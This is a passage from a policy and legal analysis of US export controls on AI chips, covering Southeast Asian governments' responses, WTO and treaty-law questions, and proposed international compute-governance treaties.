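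Thailand was also conciliatory. Kirida Bhaopichitr, a vice minister for commerce, told CNBC that the country was "prepared", did not want to be a hub for sending chips on to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia's response was to review the rule and ask industry about its effects on investment (both responses reported in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks missing their chips.

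Malaysia had more at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he was still asking Washington for more information about the licences and about services that data centres provide to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that his ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially sent its requirements.

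By 1 December, Johari was also complaining that Malaysia lacked proper records of who was importing Nvidia's chips, and he asked the United States for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). BIS will collect much of this information through licence applications and exporters' reports. Unless BIS shares it, Malaysian customs officers will have less information for finding smuggled chips than officials in Washington. Singapore's home affairs ministry similarly complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its own investigations despite repeated requests, according to Ng's *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (2026).

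On the same day, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. It would not accept any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presented this as a response to the November rule, but the condition Anwar described doesn't closely match that rule. BIS requires licences for chips entering Malaysia, and its summary doesn't mention requiring American companies to send their Malaysian output to the United States. Anwar had raised the matter with Trump and the US trade representative, so he may have been describing wider trade talks.

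Anwar did not expect the American condition to cause trouble, because Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He pointed to Nvidia and to Google's $15 billion project in the country. This supports the assumption about American leverage on which the 2025 rule was based, at least for a government that wants American investment as well as American chips.

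Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact. Galão (2026), in *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil*, treated the licence requirement as part of a broader quarrel between Lula's and Trump's governments, alongside American pressure on Brazilian farm exports. A Brazilian official who takes that view has little reason to think stricter customs checks would get the country off the list.

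The Southeast Asian responses were more practical than the European ones of early 2025, when Poland and the European Commission mainly asked why they had been left out. This time BIS had named a problem and threatened consequences, and a government accused of tolerating smuggling can respond by offering inspections. However, much of the cooperation began before the rule. Singapore opened its investigation of several companies in February 2025, and Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025.

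### Companies and Congress

Data-centre companies wanted to know how far the rule would change. Serene Nah, who runs the American company Digital Realty in Asia-Pacific, stressed that it was "still an interim rule", although it already binds companies. In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for guidance and support to help companies with licensing.

BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advised companies to concentrate on the 12 million TPP threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres. It also suggested that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from those that serve everyone else. Existing services need their licences 29 days after the comment period closes, so an operator cannot safely wait to see whether BIS changes the threshold.

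The law firm discussed the rule alongside predictions that Congress would closely scrutinise how the administration handles chip diversion to China. Congress could pass a resolution rejecting the new rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law on which Senator Warren based her request to the GAO. The president can veto such a resolution, so hearings and demands for documents are more realistic forms of pressure.

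### The rules of 2025 and 2026 compared

| | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Everywhere, with exceptions for most orders | Countries already under licence before 2025, plus five more; anywhere abroad if Chinese companies will rent more than 12 million TPP |
| Limits on quantity | Fixed allocations for countries and limits for approved companies | No country caps; 12 million TPP triggers a licence for remote access |
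| Criteria for listing a country | Two general criteria, without country assessments | "Higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, without country assessments |
| Route to better treatment | Government assurances and company approval, but no procedure for changing tier | A power to add countries; no removal procedure in the rule's summary |
| US companies building abroad | One approval for all middle-tier countries, with security conditions and geographical limits | No country licence in the five, if the exporter reports the shipment |
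| German or Japanese companies building in Malaysia | Could seek the same approval as US companies | Need a licence |
| Unpublished model weights | Licence above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | No specific control |

The new rule affects far fewer countries than the one it replaced, but in some respects it is stricter for a Malaysian company. The company no longer has the small-order exception or a published allocation to plan around, although it may get many more chips than the old allocation allowed if officials approve them.

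American companies have gained the most. The November rule has no equivalent of the 7% limit that threatened Oracle's plans in Malaysia. Malaysian owners therefore have a stronger reason to lease their data centres to American cloud companies. BIS has also dropped the security conditions attached to universal approval, so an American company can build a very large cluster in Johor without meeting the standards for guards, networks and staff that BIS considered necessary in 2025.

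That company is exempt from the licence for Malaysia but not from the remote-access control, so it still needs permission to give ByteDance access to more than 12 million TPP for training. The same threshold applies to a Japanese company in Osaka, even though BIS lets Japan have unlimited chips.

BIS thus now bases its controls somewhat less on where chips are and more on who uses them. The change is less complete than the new rule's title suggests, because under the AI Diffusion Rule BIS already considered where buyers were headquartered and restricted what some customers could train, and the new rule still lists countries. But in 2025 BIS tried to keep the largest clusters in the United States and close partners, whoever used them, while the November rule allows a cluster of any size in Malaysia if its owner is American and its customers are not Chinese.

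## Whether an exporter's terms can bind other states in law

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply with an American rule that Malaysia had never agreed to. Singapore's prime minister offered to help American officials with their checks, but said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Both governments treated the American terms as binding on companies but not on themselves, which broadly matches international law. A government can take on duties about chips by giving an assurance or joining a treaty, but BIS cannot impose them on it by regulation.

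| Obligation | Who owes it | Act of consent | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on a company | The company | A certificate, application or licence, though many US export rules apply without one | Penalties under US law, loss of approval or refusal of future supplies |
| Government assurance | The government that gives it, either in law or only politically | A public statement, exchange of letters or signed text | Loss of the extra allocation or of companies' approvals; legal responsibility only if the assurance is binding |
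| Treaty duty | Each state that joins | Usually signature and ratification | Legal responsibility to the other parties, which may suspend the treaty after a serious breach |

A company's consent does not commit its government. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required an approved Polish company to admit BIS inspectors, but under customary international law, officials need a foreign state's permission to carry out their duties on its territory. Poland could have turned away inspectors whom the company had invited. BIS could then have revoked the company's approval, but Poland would not have broken any commitment unless it had itself agreed to the inspections. A government can even forbid its companies to obey foreign rules, as the EU did in 1996 for certain American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya.

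### Treaties and outside states

The main rules on consent are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States signed it but has not ratified it. This matters less than it might seem, because the Convention largely records customary law that binds states anyway, as the legal database LegaCarta explains. Five articles deal with a "third state", meaning one that has not joined the treaty in question. The United Nations (1980) published the text in its Treaty Series:

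- Under Article 34, a treaty gives a third state neither obligations nor rights without its consent.
- Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts in writing.
- Under Article 36, a third state can receive a right more easily, because the law presumes its assent until it indicates otherwise. It must observe any conditions attached to using the right.
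- Under Article 37, changing a third state's obligation normally requires the consent of both the parties and that state. The parties cannot withdraw a right if they meant it to be irrevocable without the third state's consent.
- Under Article 38, a rule in a treaty can still come to bind a third state if it becomes part of customary international law.

Suppose the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands agree by treaty to supply AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to countries that admit inspectors. The treaty would bind those four, but Malaysia would not have to admit inspectors. Refusing to supply Malaysia would not breach Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because withholding goods does not place Malaysia under a legal duty. If Malaysia accepted the inspections in writing, they would become an obligation under Article 35.

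The exporters could also use Article 36 to give outside states a right to buy chips on condition that they admit inspectors. That would put Malaysia in a stronger position than anything BIS offered in 2025, because officials could refuse a sale even under a presumption of approval.

Unless a treaty limits it, a state has wide freedom to stop trading with another state. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervention in another state's affairs, but did breach a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. Whether a state can lawfully refuse to sell therefore depends largely on what it has already promised.

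### When an assurance is binding

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "memorandum" can be a treaty and a "framework agreement" may not be one. The test is whether the governments meant to create legal obligations. Lawyers judge this from wording such as "shall" rather than "intends to", from clauses on entry into force and disputes, and from how the governments treated the document afterwards. A single government can also bind itself by a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had intended them to be binding.

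The AI Diffusion Rule left open whether a government's assurances would bind it in law. It referred to a government's "commitment" to protect chips and let the United States decide whether the assurances were appropriate. A signed text in which Poland undertook to change its export laws could have been a treaty, unlike a letter expressing a wish to cooperate.

India's joint statement with the United States in February 2025 looks political rather than legally binding, since it gave India no specific duty on export controls. The UAE's promises of May 2025 are harder to classify. They were more specific, covering both investment and national security regulations, but the published descriptions do not establish that either government meant them to be legally enforceable.

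Whether an agreement is legally binding matters more to the recipient than to the supplier. The United States could still stop the chips if the UAE broke a purely political promise, but the UAE would have no legal claim and no comparable way to retaliate if the United States broke one. A binding agreement could oblige the United States to keep approving exports for as long as the UAE met its terms. American officials had little reason to offer that commitment when they could get similar promises without it.

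### Chips made outside the United States

The case for letting a seller set its own terms is simplest when the goods are in the seller's country. But the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to chips made in Taiwan and shipped straight to a third country.

China objected to this in its 2022 trade complaint, *Solicitud de celebración de consultas presentada por China* (WTO, 2022). China counted about 2,800 items on the US control list, about 1,000 more than international non-proliferation arrangements cover, and complained that foreign traders had to go through at least 29 steps to find out what US rules required of them. *Trade: China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports that China had also told other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the foreign direct product rules infringed their sovereign rights.

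European governments have made a similar argument to China's. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that international law gave the United States no authority over people abroad merely because they held goods of American origin. Britain and France ordered companies to carry out their contracts. The United States lifted the measures after about five months, without conceding the legal point.

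States normally regulate conduct on their own territory and by their own nationals. They also claim some authority over foreign conduct that threatens their security, though they disagree about how far it extends. The American claim is strongest over a foreign chip factory that keeps buying American machines, because the factory knows the conditions and the United States can respond to a breach by withholding further machines, without acting on foreign soil.

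The argument weakens the further a product is removed from the original American one. The control on model weights would have covered a model that a French company trained in Lyon on chips made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that the danger applied "with equal force" to weights produced abroad with American technology. That may be true, but it does not explain why the United States, rather than France, should decide where the French company may send its weights. BIS removed this control in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of its chip rule.

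### Equal treatment and the security exception

The United States is also a member of the WTO, whose main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). On its face, the AI Diffusion Rule conflicts with two GATT articles. Article I requires a member that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country to give the same advantage to like exports bound for every other member. Under the rule, a German company could buy unlimited chips without a licence, while a Polish one could not. Article XI bans most limits on exports other than taxes and similar charges. It specifically mentions export licences and quotas, and the rule's country allocation of 790 million TPP is a quota. Both articles apply more easily to chips leaving the United States than to chips going from Taiwan to Poland.

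The United States would rely on Article XXI, which allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms or other supplies for a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the text and the main rulings on it.

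No WTO panel interpreted the exception until *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods passing through Russia to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia answered that the exception was self-judging, meaning that a government only had to invoke it. The United States, a third party in the case, argued that the panel had no legal criteria for reviewing a country's view of its own security.

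The panel rejected both arguments. The list of three situations would serve little purpose, it reasoned, if each government could decide for itself whether one of them existed. The panel found support in the negotiations of 1947, when an American delegate had warned that an exception for any security measure "would permit anything under the sun". It then divided the decision into steps:

1. The panel decides whether there was a war or other emergency, and whether the government acted during it. Ordinary political or economic differences do not count.
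2. The government identifies its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more specifically it has to explain them.
3. The panel checks that the measure is not implausible as a way to protect those interests.
4. The government alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia passed this test because of its armed conflict with Ukraine. The plausibility step was so lenient that *Separating the political from the economic*, an academic study of the case, calls the panel's reasoning on it circular. The United States told other members that the report was "seriously flawed" and that it had held its own view for over 70 years. The panel's reading of the text is still better, because the American reading leaves the three listed situations with almost no function.

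Later panels have ruled against governments under this test. In 2020, a panel found no plausible link between Saudi Arabia's security interests and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022, another found that American tariffs on steel and aluminium were not a response to a war or other emergency, as Kanth reported.

No panel has applied these steps to AI chips. The United States would have a reasonable defence of its 2022 controls on China, because BIS cited weapons design and military decision-making, which fits the wording on military supplies. It would be harder for the United States to establish an emergency in its relations with China, although the 2019 panel's definition of an emergency included "heightened tension or crisis".

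Limits on chips for Poland or Switzerland would be harder to defend. Neither is in a crisis with the United States, and most of their buyers are civilian. American lawyers could argue that the limits stopped chips from reaching China. The 2019 ruling partly supports this argument, because the panel accepted Russian transit bans meant to prevent evasion of other sanctions. But BIS also wanted to preserve American technological leadership, and the panel warned against relabelling trade interests as essential security interests.

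The November 2026 rule raises the same difficulty for Brazil, since a panel following the 2019 approach would probably want a fuller explanation than BIS gave for listing the country. The WTO's agreement on services has a very similar security exception, so a dispute over renting chips would raise many of the same questions.

### China's WTO complaint

China filed its complaint, DS615, on 12 December 2022, days after the steel ruling. It challenged the October 2022 chip controls under the WTO agreements on goods, services, investment measures and intellectual property. To show that the controls had a commercial purpose, China cited the American law that treats technological leadership as a matter of national security. It also quoted a speech in which Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The complaint also covers any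 later amendment, replacement or extension of the controls, so China could try to bring in parts of the 2025 and 2026 rules.

The complaint was a formal request for consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute. A spokesman for the US Trade Representative responded that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). The United States let Taiwan join the consultations in a letter from its WTO ambassador, Pagán (2023), who repeated that WTO dispute settlement could not review national security issues. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the United States rejected Russia's request to join on the same day because of the invasion of Ukraine. In April 2023, China asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to notify the WTO of an alleged agreement to restrict chip exports,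 according to another Taipei Times (2023) report.

The case appears to have gone no further than the request for consultations. The US Trade Representative's summary of the case lists no panel or ruling, although China could have asked for a panel from February 2023.

China would have gained little from winning at the WTO. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, so it could negate a ruling by appealing, as the National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* pointed out. The United States did this with the steel ruling in January 2023. China may also want to keep the security exception broad for its own export controls, such as those on rare earths. In the Russian case, China accepted that the panel could review the exception, but urged "extreme caution" and spoke of a member's "sole discretion" over its security interests.

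### No duty to sell and no other supplier

The best legal argument for supplier-imposed duties is that nobody has a general right to buy another country's technology. If the United States may refuse to sell at all, it seems odd to forbid it from attaching conditions to a sale. A buyer who dislikes inspections can do without the chips and is legally no worse off than before.

This argument treats the government as the seller, but the chips belong to Nvidia and its customers, who wanted to complete the sales that BIS was restricting. When it joined the WTO, the United States accepted limits on restricting private exports, subject to exceptions. The argument also fits American goods better than Taiwanese ones, because when BIS tells a factory in Taiwan not to supply a Polish buyer, it is restricting another country's exports.

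Buyers can reply that they have little real choice when the alternative to American terms is no advanced chips. The rule's designers counted on the leverage that came from this lack of good alternatives. Anwar Ibrahim's remark that Malaysia had "no other choice" fits this view.

A government that accepts an exporter's harsh terms because it needs chips has usually still consented to them in law. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. The states that negotiated the Convention discussed adding economic pressure, but only condemned it in a separate declaration. If unequal bargaining power made consent void, few agreements between large and small states would be valid.

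The buyers' argument is stronger against some of the conditions. Requirements to guard a data centre and account for its chips directly address the risk of diversion. Requiring a Polish company to follow American limits on investment in China has much less to do with that risk, and it affects economic choices that a state would normally make for itself. Even in that case, the Nicaragua judgment suggests that economic pressure alone would rarely amount to unlawful intervention.

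### What a treaty would add

A treaty would give governments duties of their own. Malaysia could agree to admit inspectors, change its customs law and share records with the other parties, none of which a data-centre company can promise on the government's behalf. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The WTO admitted it as a "separate customs territory", and a chip treaty could use a similar category.

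The parties to a treaty could also make the duties reciprocal. In 2025, BIS offered recipients very little reciprocity, apart from a promise not to restrict the use of finished models abroad more than at home. Under a treaty, the United States might have to report its own large clusters or open them to inspection on the same terms as Malaysia. This would not be guaranteed, because a government with no other source of chips might still accept an unequal text, but it would at least take part in the drafting.

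Treaty terms are also harder to change. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, without asking any recipient. A party to a treaty normally needs the others' agreement to amend its duties. It may be able to withdraw, but treaties often require notice, and the Vienna Convention sets a default of 12 months' notice where a treaty implies a right to withdraw without specifying the terms. A company deciding whether to build a data centre would therefore have more warning of a change than it had in 2025.

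Finally, a treaty could provide a neutral forum for disputes. Poland could have used it to contest limits on its buyers that German buyers did not face, and an approved company's government could have challenged the revocation of that approval. The WTO's experience suggests that the drafters would have to settle in advance who appoints the judges if one party refuses to cooperate, and who decides whether a security exception applies. If each party could decide for itself whether the exception applies, a recipient would have little more protection than it had under BIS's regulations.

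## Treaty proposals that rely on chip suppliers, tested against the US record

Several published proposals would use access to AI chips to make a treaty worth joining and costly to leave. They fall into four designs, according to who decides which countries get chips:

- one supplier alone;
- a group of suppliers with common terms;
- a treaty whose parties withhold chips from all other states (a "withholding treaty");
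- a treaty that sets the criteria but leaves suppliers to issue the licences (a "licensing treaty").

Three of the main proposals date from 2023 and 2024, so their authors could not draw on the experience of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### One supplier alone

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States set the conditions, judged whether recipients met them and owed very little in return. Other countries had no treaty to join, so all of them were in effect non-parties.

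The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted Washington to keep country tiers in a revised form. It recommended treating India, Israel and Poland better, taking a harder line on smuggling to China, and using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, preferred a partner-by-partner approach, much like the one the Trump administration was already taking. It supported more data centres in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with safeguards to ensure that neither country overtook the United States in computing power. Unlike a security standard, which a recipient can meet by hiring guards and keeping records, this condition requires the recipient to stay behind the United States.

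### A group of suppliers

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies start with something like COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls against the Communist bloc. The United States and these allies together contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

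The members would negotiate standards through a central organisation and write them into national law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would review one another. Suppliers would withhold chips, and perhaps large amounts of cloud computing, from states outside the group. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its own access. O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to accept the whole package, so the group could eventually become a withholding treaty.

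*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent for coordinated controls. Having fewer suppliers should make chips easier to control than nuclear goods. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) counted between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that the nuclear group covers, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. But as O'Keefe acknowledged, chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Refusing to sell them therefore harms the buyer more and gives it more reason to find another source.

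### A treaty whose parties withhold chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. The parties would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of BIS's threshold for controlled models, and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy. Either member could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body, and inspectors from both would have to approve each monitored run in writing.

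Under Article VI of the draft, the technical body would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Chip sales between parties would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to anyone else a presumption of denial. Transfers of chipmaking machines, even between parties, would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, because a factory could go on supplying a country long after that country had left the treaty, whereas chips last only a few years. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement like the one under which it already accepts international nuclear inspections.

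Non-parties would face a chip embargo. If one were working towards superintelligence, the parties could also impose sanctions and, if those failed, use other means to disrupt the work.

Belfield proposed a milder version, the Secure Chips Agreement. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop safeguards, monitor compliance and help countries benefit from AI. States without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. Suppliers would first give each chip a unique identifier and enter it in a registry. Later they would record changes of custody and face random audits.

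### A treaty that leaves licensing to suppliers

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify governments instead of companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt international standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them. Those standards might require national licences for models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips.

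Other countries would enforce the standards by banning imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Suppliers would keep their own licensing systems, and Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary but not sufficient for a licence.

After some lead time, the organisation could also require countries to put these trade restrictions into their own law as a condition of certification. Punishment for breaking the agreement would then follow automatically, whereas governments normally have to find the political will to impose it. A government that wanted to avoid it would have to persuade others to change the rules.

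*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds quantity controls to this kind of design. National agencies would issue the licences in line with global safety standards. They would consider the type of chip, the buyer, the intended use and the volume, and could cap how many chips one buyer may purchase. This resembles the AI Diffusion Rule's combination of buyer categories and quotas, except that several states would have agreed the standards.

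### The six-point test

The table compares the designs on six problems that arose in the US record. The comparison favors the treaties because they are still only proposals, while the US rules have faced lobbying, smuggling and a change of president.

| | One supplier | Supplier group | Withholding treaty | Licensing treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and a way up | Poor in 2025, but the supplier could fix this | Depends on whether buyers can join | Join and comply | Audits and help with meeting the standards |
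| Duties on the supplier | Very few | Mostly owed to other suppliers | Heavy | The supplier needs certification too |
| Survival of a change of government | Failed in 2025 | Uncertain if the United States leaves | Depends on the United States and China | Vulnerable if a large market leaves |
| Limits that track technology | Quick to change, but badly designed in 2025 | Slow if every member must agree | Emergency changes for 30 days | Needs updates to national rules |
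| Remote access | Controlled since November 2026 | Easier to check in members' territory | Inspectors monitor what chips do | Licensed data centres check customers |
| Equal treatment of similar states | Failed in 2025 and 2026 | Equal only for members | Equal presumption for chips, unequal votes | Equal standards, but possibly unequal licences |

### Criteria and equal treatment

A single supplier could publish clear criteria for access to chips, but it would then have less to bargain with, because every country that met them would get chips. The UAE gained its new status in 2026 partly through investments that a security standard would not have required. Carnegie's advice to improve the tiers conflicts with its advice to make deals with swing states, because better tiers would make access more predictable and the deals depend on keeping it negotiable.

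A reasonable argument for discretion in negotiating with the Gulf states is that countries present different risks, and that a government might satisfy a checklist on paper while letting smugglers operate. This argument does not explain the treatment of Poland, whose officials asked what was wrong and never got an answer.

A supplier group might split the EU again. If membership followed the supply chain, Germany and the Netherlands would help set the terms, and Poland would have to accept them. O'Keefe would avoid this by letting most states join and by giving the intended recipients of benefit-sharing a large part in designing it. But a recipient that left the agreement might keep any chips and model weights it had received. Subsidised access to finished models would be safer for the suppliers, who could cut it off. It would also leave recipients dependent on Washington, which CSIS expected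 them to resist.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, all parties would have the same presumption of approval for chips, but only two would have votes on the Executive Council, which could expand if its members agreed. Trager and colleagues wanted both leading and less advanced AI states represented on their organisation's board. They suggested reserving some seats for whichever states were most advanced at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that power would shift as the technology spread.

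Their licensing treaty also offers countries the clearest way to improve their standing. They point to civil aviation, where an international agency audits governments and helps them correct problems. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. With a similar audit, Poland would at least have learned which standard it had failed. The proposed AI organisation could also monitor companies on behalf of governments that cannot afford their own regulator.

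The phrase "necessary but not sufficient" is the weak point, because it would let the United States sell unlimited chips to Germany and cap sales to Poland even if both were certified, which would bring back the tiers. Suppliers would reply that they cannot leave the final decision on a security risk to an international organisation. As a compromise, a treaty could let them refuse a certified state only if they give reasons and accept some form of review.

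The claim that better criteria would lead governments to change their laws is only an inference, because the US record is a single case in which the criteria were vague and governments had four months to act on them.

### Duties on the supplier itself

Withholding chips is a poor way to discipline the country that controls their supply. Trager and colleagues' proposal deals with this problem more directly than the others, because other countries could ban imports of American AI products if the United States were not certified. But those countries may depend on American AI services as much as on American chips, and the EU would find such a ban expensive to enforce.

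Members of existing supplier groups often follow a "no undercut" policy, under which no member sells what another has refused to sell. This stops buyers from shopping around for a willing exporter, but does not protect them from an unfair refusal. O'Keefe also wanted procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Such procedures might have given the Netherlands or Japan a say in the American rule in January 2025, but they would have helped Poland only if it had been a member of the group.

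The draft by Scher and colleagues would impose the heaviest duties. The United States would have to stop its largest training runs, register all clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s within 120 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Chinese inspectors would have access to American data centres. In 2025, American companies fought much lighter rules that applied mostly to data centres abroad. The best defence of the draft is that it assumes governments have become far more afraid of superintelligence than they are now. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist.

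### Changes of government

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after four months under a new president. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) changed the terms for some chip sales to China exactly a year after the rule appeared. In March 2026, BIS withdrew a draft that, according to Fudan University, would have tied licensing decisions to how much computing power a company wanted. Tom's Hardware reported that the Commerce Department also denied reports that it was returning to the 2025 rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

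The government's legal powers far outlasted all of these terms. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the underlying export control law remained intact after the rule ended. A US letter later required a licence to provide Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. International users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. Foreign customers therefore have to plan for permissions that may be withdrawn and new restrictions that may come with little warning.

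Supporters of unilateral controls can point out that both administrations kept strict controls on China, and that a single supplier can quickly drop a rule that isn't working. This flexibility helps the supplier, but it is much less useful to a government that has to change its laws before it can receive chips.

In a supplier group, Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle keep to the common terms after the United States dropped them, but it is hard to imagine Taiwan blocking a sale by an American company once Washington had approved it.

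A treaty would probably last longer than a regulation, but it could still fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes shared export controls under which members would in effect need a licence from an international authority to sell chips to listed countries. It rates such an agreement as difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break it. Scher and colleagues try to limit the damage with restrictions on chipmaking machines and a power to cap annual chip production, which would make it harder for a country to build up its capacity and then leave.

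Trager and colleagues warn that if a few large markets left their system, others might follow. Putting the trade restrictions into national law would slow these departures, but a government could keep the law and stop enforcing it, as BIS did with the AI Diffusion Rule. The proposed organisation would therefore need to check whether governments enforce the restrictions, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money-laundering laws.

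This lesson about political survival is based on one change of president. The controls on China survived it, so the record does not show that every supplier's terms are equally fragile.

### Limits that follow the technology

A treaty may need both a threshold for dangerous training and limits on chip allocations. The threshold should fall as developers learn to do more with fewer operations, while the allocations should rise as leading clusters grow, or recipients will fall steadily further behind. In 2025 BIS set both its training threshold and its country allocation at fixed levels.

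Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, their limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two years to have the same effect. The head of the technical body could make an urgent change at once, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient methods, because otherwise the limit would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers, which they consider neither practical nor desirable to monitor.

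Trager and colleagues also expect thresholds to change, but their system depends on national regulators to adopt each update. A supplier group that needed unanimous agreement could be even slower, as Russia's obstruction of existing control lists suggests. Speed is the best argument for letting a single supplier set the limits. BIS, for example, introduced its remote-access control without first publishing a proposal and applied it to new shipments immediately.

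### Remote access

Export controls on AI chips assume that someone can verify who uses the chips after a sale, detect diversion through other countries and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide none of these abilities. The rule of November 2026 closed a legal gap, but exporters and data centres still have to find out who their customers are and what those customers are doing.

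A supplier group could help enforce rules on chips used abroad. For example, Tencent used Nvidia chips through a Japanese cloud provider, and Japanese officials can inspect a company in Osaka more easily than BIS can. If Japan had agreed to the same terms as the US, Washington would not have to rely on its control over the original chip sale.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would check chips in member countries for prohibited training. Non-parties could therefore still rent those chips, although the treaty could ban this later. A cloud company would no longer have to decide whether ByteDance was training a language model or ranking videos. This would require monitoring every cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold about 1/47 of BIS's limit for remote access.

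In the system Trager and colleagues describe, licensed data centres would refuse unlicensed AI developers and report customers training frontier models. By combining these reports, regulators could notice a developer splitting a training run among ten providers, which might go undetected under the American rule.

Chips could eventually carry out some of the checks themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that many buyers in countries under suspicion would want a reliable way to prove they were following their licence conditions. Such proof would let a supplier judge the buyer on its own conduct and rely less on its country's reputation. But Scher and colleagues, using an earlier estimate, expect that it will take two to five more years to develop mechanisms that could withstand tampering by a capable state.

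### A sample clause

A licensing treaty could reuse several parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. One possible clause would read:

1. *Supplier Parties shall license exports of advanced chips to each certified Party until the total licensed by all suppliers reaches that Party's allocation.*
2. *Each allocation starts at 790 million TPP. It rises in proportion to the largest training cluster that any Party declared 12 months earlier, and does not fall.*
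3. *Every Party, including each supplier, shall require data centres with more than 12 million TPP to report their chips twice a year, obtain a yearly security assessment and admit the treaty's inspectors.*
4. *A supplier that refuses a licence within an allocation shall give written reasons within 30 days. The other Party may ask a neutral panel to review the refusal.*
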